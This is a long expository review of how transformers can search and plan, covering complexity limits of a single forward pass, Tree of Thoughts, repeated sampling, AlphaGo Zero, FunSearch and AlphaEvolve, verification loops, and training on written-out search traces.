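A single pass has to determine whether one node can be reached from another within its fixed number of layers. It can move faster than one connection at a time by joining two known routes end to end to make one twice as long. From 1→4 and 4→7 the network can conclude that 7 is reachable from 1, and from 7→3 and 3→8 that 8 is reachable from 7. Joining these results gives the full route of four connections after two rounds, and k rounds cover routes of up to 2^k connections. The number of rounds needed grows logarithmically with the size of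 the graph, so a fixed-depth network that uses this method runs out of layers on large enough graphs. A constant-depth method would make TC0 equal to NL, another class that theorists believe is larger.

### One long trace or many short ones

A generate-and-test loop can also make many passes by sampling short, independent answers and choosing among them. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared this with writing one long trace. Their task uses a graph with two identical but separate parts. Given a starting node and two possible targets, the model must identify which target is in the same part as the start.

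A single trace of polynomial length can provably solve every instance of the problem. A majority vote over a polynomial number of constant-length traces does barely better than a coin flip, assuming that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. Each short trace and the vote count are TC0 computations, so the whole procedure is also in TC0, the same limit that applies to one pass.

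The claim that one long trace can do as much as exponentially many short ones comes from a simplified model, in which a program can only look up the neighbours of one node of the graph at a time. If the two parts are plain chains of m connections with shuffled labels, m − 1 lookups are enough to find the answer. With (m − 2)/2 or fewer, a program is right exactly half the time, and a vote among any number of such programs is no more accurate.

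A harder graph has d junctions in a row, with two paths from each to the next. One path is twice as long as the other, and nothing at the junction shows which is shorter. In a version of the model where the program must explore outward from the start, a program with a budget slightly below one and a half times the length of the shortest route beats guessing by a margin that shrinks exponentially with d, so voting would need exponentially many runs. A single run with a budget slightly more than twice that length almost always succeeds when there are many junctions.

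Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on graphs of this type with dead ends added. On the largest graphs, networks trained to write out a depth-first search always found a valid route. Those trained to write only the shortest route succeeded 0.0% of the time, because they could not tell the branches at a junction apart and had not learned to recover from a wrong turn. On a smaller graph, existing models such as Qwen3-32B needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and drawing more samples helped little below that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that no theory directly supports the question-asking model as a description of transformers, and that their results cover only graph problems.

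This suggests that an operator can meaningfully restrict search by cutting the connection between calls, even if a scaffold still selects among the outputs. The scaffold can choose the best of many shallow attempts, but it may need an impractical number of them for problems with long chains of dependent steps.

### Written steps compared with steps in vectors

Some networks repeat their computation without writing intermediate tokens. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, and other designs feed the final vector back in as the next input. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) groups these designs as latent thought and compares them with written traces.

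The number of written steps corresponds to the size of a circuit, and the number of latent steps to its depth. For example, a model can work out where shuffled cups end up after 1,024 moves by combining the moves in pairs, which takes 1,023 operations arranged in ten rounds. A model that writes out its steps produces the results one after another, while a latent model can do each round in one step if it is wide enough to hold all the intermediate results. On inputs of length n, latent models with about (log n)² steps can solve problems that models with written traces of the same length cannot, provided that circuits of depth (log n)² are more powerful than those of depth log n.

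Trained models showed the same difference. On graph connectivity with 32 nodes, a looped transformer reached 95.8% accuracy with four loops and 99.0% with six. Models that wrote out their steps reached 81.4% with 16 steps, 88.2% with 32 and 100% with 64. Each loop takes more computation than a token because it recomputes the vectors for the whole sequence, but Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is comparable.

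A model that reasons by sampling written tokens can make random choices partway through a computation. It can therefore run randomised algorithms that estimate how many solutions a problem has or draw one of them at random. Latent steps are deterministic, so latent models cannot match this if, as Xu and Sato assume, some of these counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones.

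### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Reachability is planning in a world where every action has a known result. When results are uncertain, as they are for a warehouse robot whose wheels slip, the standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). A policy specifies an action for each state, or for each state and stage if the number of remaining steps matters. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

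For a fixed number of steps, a program can find the best policy by working backwards. Let V₀(s) = 0 for every state, and let Vₖ(s) be the highest expected reward with k steps to go. Then

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ].

Each round is a search because it evaluates every action in each state and keeps the best one. A round requires only shallow calculations: products, sums and a maximum. But each round depends on the results of the previous one, so planning 100 steps ahead takes 100 rounds.

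These rounds probably can't be compressed into constant depth in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If a TC0 circuit could find the best policy, every efficient program would have a fast parallel version, which hardly any theorist believes. A transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can find the best policy, because the problem is in P. The difficulty comes from chance, since fast parallel methods exist when every action has only one possible outcome. Those methods work much like joining routes end to end in a graph.

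The theorem applies to solving any decision process given as input, not to a policy for one particular process. Someone could compute the best actions for a single warehouse in advance and train an amortised policy to reproduce them. A chess network can likewise be trained in advance, because the rules never change. A general-purpose model given a new problem in its prompt has had no such preparation. Even then, the theorem concerns only finding the best policy in the worst case, so a single pass may still find a good policy.

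Computation in advance helps less when the planner cannot see the full state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that in this case, even after unlimited computation in advance, most likely no efficient procedure can carry out the best policy step by step. Training is a form of computation in advance, so this result limits both amortised policies and written traces of polynomial length.

The complexity of planning also depends on how the problem is described. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, by Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, reports cases ranging from highly parallelisable to ones that need exponential memory. One source of difficulty is that a short input can ask for a plan with many steps, since the number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and their co-authors proved that finding the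 best policy is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives the number of steps in binary. Such problems provably need exponential time in general, so no trace of polynomial length can solve them all.

### How far the theorems apply to real models

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs of one fixed length, even a circuit of depth three can compute any yes-or-no function if it has enough gates, because it can list every input for which the answer is yes. The theorems therefore don't rule out any search on small problems. For example, a shallow circuit could check all 3,888 sequences of the four-number game in parallel. Depth alone barely limits reachability either, since thirty rounds of joining routes would find routes up to about a billion connections long. A real network would more likely run out of room for all the partial routes, or fail to learn the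 method.

At a precision of log n bits, the claims about natural problems such as the cups and graphs depend on unproved conjectures. If TC0 equals P, a single pass might do much more than expected. With a fixed number of bits, no conjecture is needed, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

The theorems also concern what some setting of the weights can compute, and training may not find that setting. The upper limits still apply to trained networks, because they hold for every setting of the weights. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, so a trained network may fall short of them. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on regular languages that they can in principle recognise.

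Controlled experiments suggest that transformers can learn to use written steps. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the game with the cups. Networks that wrote out the arrangement after each move solved the task well, while those without written steps mostly scored around 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Training networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without letting them read their predictions back helped much less, so the benefit did not come only from the extra information in the training data.

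Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, looked for the same bottleneck in general-purpose language models. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) had proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a transformer with a given number of layers fails at a task with that many dependent steps if the input is long enough. For the models Kurtulush studied, the input would have to exceed 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, so the theorem only motivates the experiment.

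The study compared direct answers with written reasoning in three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and all 164 problems from a programming test. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on one mathematics benchmark and 256 on the programming test. Responses with written reasoning were limited to 2,048. Kurtulush registered the hypotheses in advance, although some results for one model were already available.

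Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks. On two multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, it added between 0 and 4.6 points, although Kurtulush had predicted that it would reduce accuracy there. On the programming test, it raised the larger Qwen model's score by 23.2 points but lowered the smaller one's by 28.7, which remains unexplained.

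The clearest evidence comes from sorting school mathematics problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Calculations needed | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last group had only 14 problems, but the model showed a similar decline on the other mathematics benchmark. Writing helped about as much on versions of the school problems with different names and numbers, so memorised answers do not explain its benefit.

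The link to complexity classes is weaker. Kurtulush labels the mathematics benchmarks P-complete, but the school math problems take only two to eight steps, and a collection of short problems has no complexity class. The knowledge questions are also weak evidence that shallow tasks need no written steps. The models may have seen these questions in training, and they already answered up to 95% of them correctly without reasoning.

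Written reasoning also gives a model more total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this extra computation from the benefit of storing intermediate results. The distinction doesn't matter for a per-pass certificate, because both effects come from running more passes.

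## Experiments that put a search procedure around a fixed model

If an experimenter keeps a network's weights fixed and changes only the program that calls it, any certificate about a single forward pass still holds, and any difference in performance comes from the program. Researchers have made this comparison with game-playing networks for about a decade and with language models since about 2023.

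### AlphaGo Zero with and without its tree search

Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses this network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it works.

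Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of continuations explored so far. At every position, the program takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The program therefore tries probable moves early, and U shrinks as a move's visits add up. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it once and adds the evaluation to the averages along the path. After many simulations, the program uses the visit counts to choose which move to play.

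Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with five seconds per move, along with a player that ran the same network without search and took the most probable move. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 and the raw network 3,055. By the usual formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though a gap that wide is extrapolated from games against programs rated between the two. The gap is also much larger than the 566 points that 400 simulations added to Leela's chess network. The AlphaGo Zero comparison slightly favours the search, because the search uses the network's estimate of who will win and the raw player ignores it.

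Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was strong. It was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used tree search to beat the European champion in 2015. Silver (2016) had already reported that AlphaGo's networks, without any lookahead, matched the best programs that simulated thousands of games. AlphaGo Zero's network was strong partly because it was trained to reproduce the choices of its own tree search. The results of each round of search were therefore built into the network used in the next round.

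*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey, describes training language models on good solutions found by search. A fixed model's weights may therefore already reflect earlier searches, and an experiment that puts a search procedure around the model measures only what further search adds at inference time.

### How Tree of Thoughts works

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment of this kind with a language model, used GPT-4. A program keeps a tree of partial solutions and calls the model at each node. Anyone who applies the method to a new problem has to make four choices.

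The first question is how to divide a solution into steps, which Yao and colleagues call thoughts. A step should be small enough for the model to produce several different good ones, and large enough for it to judge whether the step is likely to lead to a solution. In the Game of 24, each step is one equation. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.

To generate candidates, the program can sample several continuations independently. This suits steps as long as a paragraph, because the samples will differ. Independent samples of short steps, such as equations, would often repeat each other, so for these the program asks the model for a list of possible next steps in a single prompt.

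In the Game of 24, the program then evaluates each candidate by asking the model whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The prompt encourages the model to try a few quick calculations and use common sense. For example, 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it. The program samples this judgement three times for each candidate and converts the answers into a score. When a partial solution is hard to score on its own, as with a plan for a piece of writing, the model can compare several and vote for one.

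Finally, a search algorithm, written in a few lines of ordinary code, decides which partial solutions to extend. Breadth-first search extends all the partial solutions it has kept by one step, scores the results and keeps the best b of them. Depth-first search takes the most promising step first and backtracks when the evaluation falls below a threshold.

### What the Game of 24 results isolate

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that sorts them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard.

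| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, revised up to 10 times after being told it was wrong | 27% |
| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33% |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search keeping 1 candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree search keeping 5 candidates per step | 74% |

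Majority voting samples more chains without evaluating them, and its success rate is only five points higher than that of a single chain. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, which is seldom true here.

The 49% figure assumes an oracle, because it counts a game as solved if any of the 100 chains was right. No method of choosing among these chains could do better. Tree search with five candidates solved 74% without an oracle. It generated about 5,500 tokens per game, against 6,700 for the 100 chains, so its advantage did not come from producing more text. The chains probably did worse because a chain cannot undo an early mistake, and about 60% of them had already failed after their first equation. Tree search cost more, at $0.74 per game against $0.47.

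Keeping one candidate per step makes the search greedy. The program compares several next steps, commits to the best one, and never returns to the others. This raised the success rate from 4% with a single chain to 45%, so most of the total gain came with evaluating steps before committing to them. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised it further, to 74%. The first comparison is less controlled than the second because the tree search also used different prompts from the single chain, including one for judging whether the remaining numbers could reach 24.

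Yao and colleagues tested the effect of backtracking on 20 small crosswords. Their program filled in one word at a time by depth-first search and abandoned a branch when the model rated a remaining clue impossible. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought. When they replaced backtracking with a greedy procedure that could overwrite earlier words, the figure fell to 20%. The model's ratings could also lead the program to abandon a correct branch. For example, GPT-4 treated the correct answer "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda". Pruning still helped overall, since only 41.5% of the words were correct without it.

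Where a single chain already does well, the search adds little. On 100 school mathematics questions, it raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90%.

The main result also holds with another model. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran the tree search with GPT-4o on the same 100 games and solved 63%, or 66% after automatic tuning of its settings. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% for a search that uses fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. These experiments show that the model solves few of these games without the search loop. They do not rule out search within a single pass, because none of them examined the inside of the model.

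### Repeated sampling and the checker

A generate-and-test loop is simpler than a tree search. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 independent attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is very small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to kp. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) uses this approximation to explain how search can recover solutions that a model almost never produces. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% with 100 attempts and about 2% with 200.

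*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, where the project's own tests check each proposed fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved, ten attempts would solve about 82% of them. The much slower rise means that the model solves some issues easily and others almost never. Each attempt was itself a long loop of exchanges between the model and a program for browsing and editing code.

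Repeated sampling helps only if the model sometimes produces a correct answer. Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, whereas Gemma-2B's success rate rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Where sampling works, several attempts by a weaker model can cost less than one attempt by a better model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues, more than single attempts by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

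These gains depend on recognising a correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems with no automatic checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.44% with 10,000. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

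A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits how accurate a search can be. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are correct and pass the check, and another 0.5% are wrong but also pass. The first answer to pass is then correct with probability 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, however many attempts it takes. A search limited to 100 attempts returns a correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 87% with a perfect checker. Unlimited attempts would raise the 74% only to 80%.

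Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated sampling on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the usual tests, then checked them against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the usual tests but failed the hidden ones. Some did this so often that even unlimited sampling could not have raised their accuracy to that of a single GPT-4o answer.

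Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty for returning a wrong program. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and programs that pass the tests on hard tasks are more often wrong. If the penalty exceeds the value of a correct program, the best choice can be not to use a weak model at all. A proof checker avoids the problem because it accepts only valid proofs.

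Tree search relies on its evaluator even more, because the evaluator has to judge unfinished solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several kinds of tree search with best-of-N sampling, which writes N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. The experiments ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 collections of mathematics problems, with a process reward model, a second network trained to score individual steps of a solution.

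Best-of-N with eight solutions averaged 72.7%. The best tree search generated considerably more text and reached 71.9%, which was not significantly different. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so better scoring could have gained about seven points. The scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, when a tree search has to decide which branches to drop. In the Game of 24, by contrast, a few trial sums are often enough to tell whether a branch can succeed.

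*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) nevertheless reports that a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with step-by-step scoring does about as well as a model ten times its size on three mathematics sets. The two findings are compatible because one compares search with no search, while the other compares tree search with best-of-N, which also generates candidates and selects one by evaluation. Best-of-N may provide most of the benefit with less computation. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reports that tree-search methods are often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler iterative prompting.

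### Searching over programs

An evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and makes new ones from the good ones, unlike the loops described so far, in which the attempts are either independent or part of one tree. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied this method to open mathematical problems with a system called FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

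FunSearch has been applied to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines can wrap around, so one step past 2 is 0. For eight coordinates, there are around 3^1,600 possibilities. FunSearch searches for a short program that gives every point a priority, rather than searching the sets directly. A fixed procedure then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line.

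In each round, the system picks two existing programs, favouring high-scoring ones, and puts them in a prompt, ordered by score. The language model, whose weights stay fixed, writes a program that might come next in the series. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it by the size of the resulting set. The system discards the program if it crashes or breaks the rules. To avoid settling on one idea too early, the system keeps several separate populations of programs. It periodically empties the worst half of the populations and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining populations.

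FunSearch used about a million samples per experiment and found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Humans wrote the evaluator and the fixed procedure around the priority function. They later noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and used it to guide further searches.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary coding agent of the same name that extends the method from single functions to whole codebases. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the fast model Gemini Flash supplies a broad range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones. As in FunSearch, the scores come from an evaluator, which the user typically provides (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

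One of AlphaEvolve's early results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a large matrix can be repeatedly divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks.

The time needed to multiply very large n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have lowered the known upper bound on ω over decades. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowers the bound to 2.371177, an improvement about as large as most since 1990. AlphaEvolve helped design a better algorithm for an optimisation problem that mathematicians had already formulated.

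When a search loop finds a new solution, the same model might also have found it through independent sampling, so measuring the loop's contribution requires a control. *CodeEvolve* (2025) includes one. Using Qwen3-Coder-30B, it compares a full evolutionary search, a simpler one, and a version that sends the model the original prompt and starting program every time, without showing it any other solutions. One task is to fit circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With 32 circles, only the full search beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26, the simpler search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one. The results therefore depend on the information the loop passes between calls as well as the number of calls.

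The loop can also stop finding improvements. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), an evolutionary search that relied on the model's own knowledge raised the score on a molecular prediction task from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and then did not improve further. When the system could also look up research, it reached 0.815.

### Whether scaffolds still help reasoning models

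Many of these experiments used models that wrote short answers. An outside search might help reasoning models less, because they can try several approaches within one trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the reasoning model of that name, reports scores on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. A majority vote over 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer, so a long trace helped far more than voting did. But voting also raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 86.7%, eliminating about a third of its errors.

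*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight models on AIME and on difficult science questions, using beam search among other methods. Beam search keeps the N most promising partial answers at each point. This version ranked them by how probable the model made their text, with no check on whether they were correct. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell sharply once N was larger than 2, and the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed flat or declined. The beam search that Cinquin and colleagues tested had a separate evaluator. The results from Agarwal and colleagues therefore do not count against loops that bring in new information about correctness.

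*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop in which a model criticizes and revises its own proofs. The model writes a proof, reviews it and tries to improve it. The program then uses a second prompt to have the model act as a strict grader and list every error and gap. The model may remove unfounded criticisms from the list before it revises the proof and submits it for grading again. The program accepts a proof only after it passes grading five times.

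With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In an earlier evaluation, the same models wrote 32 solutions per problem and selected their own best, scoring 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. Since that baseline already included generating and selecting solutions, the difference came from criticism and revision, with the reservation that the comparison does not hold the amount of computation constant, because Huang and Yang repeated their procedure as often as they needed to.

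Gemini 2.5 Pro could write at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call, and it nearly always used them all on its first attempt, so part of the loop's benefit may come from letting the model continue reasoning past that limit. The loop also helped on other problems. On a 2025 competition for university students, outside evaluators scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop.

Together, these studies suggest that a loop still helps a reasoning model when it adds something a single trace lacks, such as a fresh check of a finished proof or agreement among independent attempts. They do not establish how much a loop still helps the strongest models of late 2026, which can do more of this within one trace.

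### Whether the search belongs to the model

A sceptic could accept every result so far and still say that the models do not search. In Tree of Thoughts, the programmer chose the algorithm, and the code stores the tree, compares the scores and determines when to backtrack. A short program could solve every Game of 24 puzzle by brute force, without a language model.

The search code contains almost nothing about the problem. Yao and colleagues used the same breadth-first loop for number games and essay plans, and everything specific to the task came from the prompts and the model. To measure how much the model contributed, they changed the model and kept the loop the same. With GPT-4 generating and judging the steps, the search solved 74% of the number games. It solved 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the judging, 31% when GPT-3.5 generated the steps and GPT-4 judged them, and 19% when GPT-3.5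 did both. In this game, the quality of the proposed steps mattered more than the quality of the judging, but both depended on the model.

How the work divides between model and code varies from one system to another:

| System | Who or what proposes | Who or what evaluates | What decides the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Network | Network | Tree-search code |
| Tree of Thoughts | Language model | Language model | Tree-search code |
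| Repeated sampling on bug reports | Language model | The project's tests | Nothing, as attempts are independent |
| FunSearch | Language model | Human-written evaluator | Code that favours high scores |
| Huang and Yang's loop | Language model | Language model | A fixed cycle of prompts |

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on board games and put a Monte Carlo tree search around it. The search code decided which line to explore next. The model proposed and evaluated moves, and it also worked out the position after each move, so the search did not need a game engine to supply the rules. In chess, the search made the model substantially stronger and brought it to grandmaster level, while examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine.

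Ownership matters mainly for control, because an operator who owns the search code can read it, limit the number of simulations or switch it off. The source of the evaluations matters too. In FunSearch, people wrote the standard for ranking candidates. In Tree of Thoughts and in Huang and Yang's loop, the ranking depends on the model's judgement, which comes from training. Hubinger and colleagues' worry about unintended criteria therefore applies to both of these, even though the search runs in plain code.

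Newer scaffolds also leave more of the decisions to the model. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes a system for developing scientific data-processing algorithms in which an agent can inspect the data, write its own evaluation code and work through several designs within each round. Its best algorithm had an error of 0.12 on held-out test data, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with a fixed sequence of steps, and 0.50 for another fixed pipeline. These results cover a single task and come from CVEvolve's developers. But because the model decides much of what to try next in such a system, the sceptic can no longer point to a few lines of code that contain the whole search.

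## Experiments that train models on written-out search

Researchers can write out an entire search as text, including dead ends, and train a model to produce such texts. The model then generates candidates, rejects them and returns to earlier states one token at a time, without the external program that Tree of Thoughts uses to store the tree and choose where to go next. Ordinary algorithms generate the training texts, so researchers know which search the model was trained on and can check its output line by line.

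### Turning a search tree into a string

In Countdown, each node of the search tree is a set of remaining numbers, and each branch is an arithmetic step. A list of the nodes in the order a search algorithm visits them records the whole search as a string. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed a common vocabulary for such lists, so that one model could learn from several algorithms.

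Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, used the same vocabulary and printed a short example, a search for 25 from the numbers 56, 58, 15 and 8. These lines from it show the main operations:

| Operation | Line in the trace |
|---|---|
| Current state, with the target in front | `Current State: 25:[15, 8, 2]` |
| Choice of what to explore | `Exploring Operation: 8*2=16` |
| New state, with an address | `Generated Node #0,0,0` |
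| Goal check | `31,25 unequal: No Solution` |
| Backtracking | `Moving to Node #0,0` |

The search begins with 58 − 56 = 2, which leaves 15, 8 and 2. It then multiplies 8 by 2 to get 16, but 15 + 16 = 31 and 16 − 15 = 1 both miss the target of 25, so it goes back to 15, 8 and 2. Multiplying 15 by 2 gives 30, which leads only to 22 and 38. The third attempt, 15 + 8 = 23 and 2 + 23 = 25, solves the problem in 35 lines. The trace repeats the remaining numbers after every move, so the model can read the current state in later passes instead of reconstructing it.

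Gandhi and colleagues left some of the search out of the text. Their solvers estimate how promising each state is and use the estimates to decide which branches to explore and which to drop, but the estimates do not appear in the trace. A model that imitates the trace has to make the same choices within the forward passes that write each line. It could compare the options there or use an amortised policy, and the text would look the same. Gandhi and colleagues chose this design because they expected a model to develop its own internal version of anything left implicit, which further training could then improve.

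### The Stream of Search experiment

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 Countdown problems, each with four numbers and a target between 10 and 100, and solved them with 12 search strategies. Ten were breadth-first searches that kept between one and five options at each level, and two were depth-first searches. Half of the strategies estimated how promising a state was by how close the sum of its numbers was to the target, and the other half by how close the sum was to one of the target's factors.

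The traces had to fit into a context of 4,096 tokens. (With five numbers instead of four, a trace can reach 60,000 tokens.) The solvers therefore explored just part of the tree, and only 57.1% of the traces reached the target.

Two models with 250 million parameters then trained on these problems from random weights, for the same number of steps. One trained on the search traces, including those from failed searches. The other trained on optimal paths, which contain only the correct steps, for all 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.27% of the problems and the optimal-path model solved 25.73%. The difference was similar for targets that had not appeared in training. The search model did better even though its training data contained about 215,000 fewer correct solutions.

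The model was slightly less accurate than the 12 solvers were on average. But the solvers had exact arithmetic and a program that kept track of the states, while the model had to do the arithmetic and track the states itself. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the model had copied one of the 12 search strategies it was trained on by measuring how many states its searches shared with those of each strategy. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of states, the overlap was highest with one of the depth-first searches, at 0.57, and lowest with a breadth-first search, at 0.27. No single strategy explains the model's behaviour, but this is weak evidence of a new strategy, because a model that switched among the 12 from problem to problem would also overlap only partly with each.

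Further training gave clearer evidence. In one method, the researchers had the model generate solutions, trained it on the correct ones, and repeated this three times. In another, a form of reinforcement learning, they rewarded traces for being correct and short. The first method raised accuracy by about five percentage points and the second by about six. The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems whose original traces had failed.

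Each of those original traces came from only one of the 12 strategies, and another might have solved the problem. The models solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

Moon and colleagues achieved larger gains by using known solutions during this kind of self-training. They first gave a stream-of-search model the beginning of a correct solution and let it continue. The model solved 73% of 200,000 training problems when given the first of the three steps, and 92% when given the first two. But it would rarely have written such perfect openings itself, and the researchers feared that training on them would damage its ability to search.

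They therefore inserted the correct steps into the model's own failed searches. If a search had missed the right first step, they replaced one of the options it had explored with that step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue from there. They repeated this for later steps until the search succeeded, then trained the model on the result. After three rounds and a stage of reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without the inserted steps solved 65% and 66%, respectively.

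### Searches in mazes and board games

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out A\* search. In a maze, A\* keeps a list of cells it has discovered but not explored. It always explores the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps remaining. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Each line of the trace records a cell's coordinates, whether the algorithm has discovered or explored it, and both numbers. Unlike a stream-of-search trace, it therefore contains the values that guide the search.

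The trained models reproduced the algorithm's trace, which was thousands of tokens long, without a wrong token on more than 90% of test mazes. Models trained on the traces also found optimal routes more often than a larger model trained only on solutions, with ten times as many examples.

The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A 45-million-parameter model that wrote out its search found an optimal solution to 90.8% of the test puzzles, compared with 86.8% for a model of the same size that gave only the solution. A larger solution-only model, with 757 million parameters, reached 92.2%, slightly more than the small model that wrote out its search.

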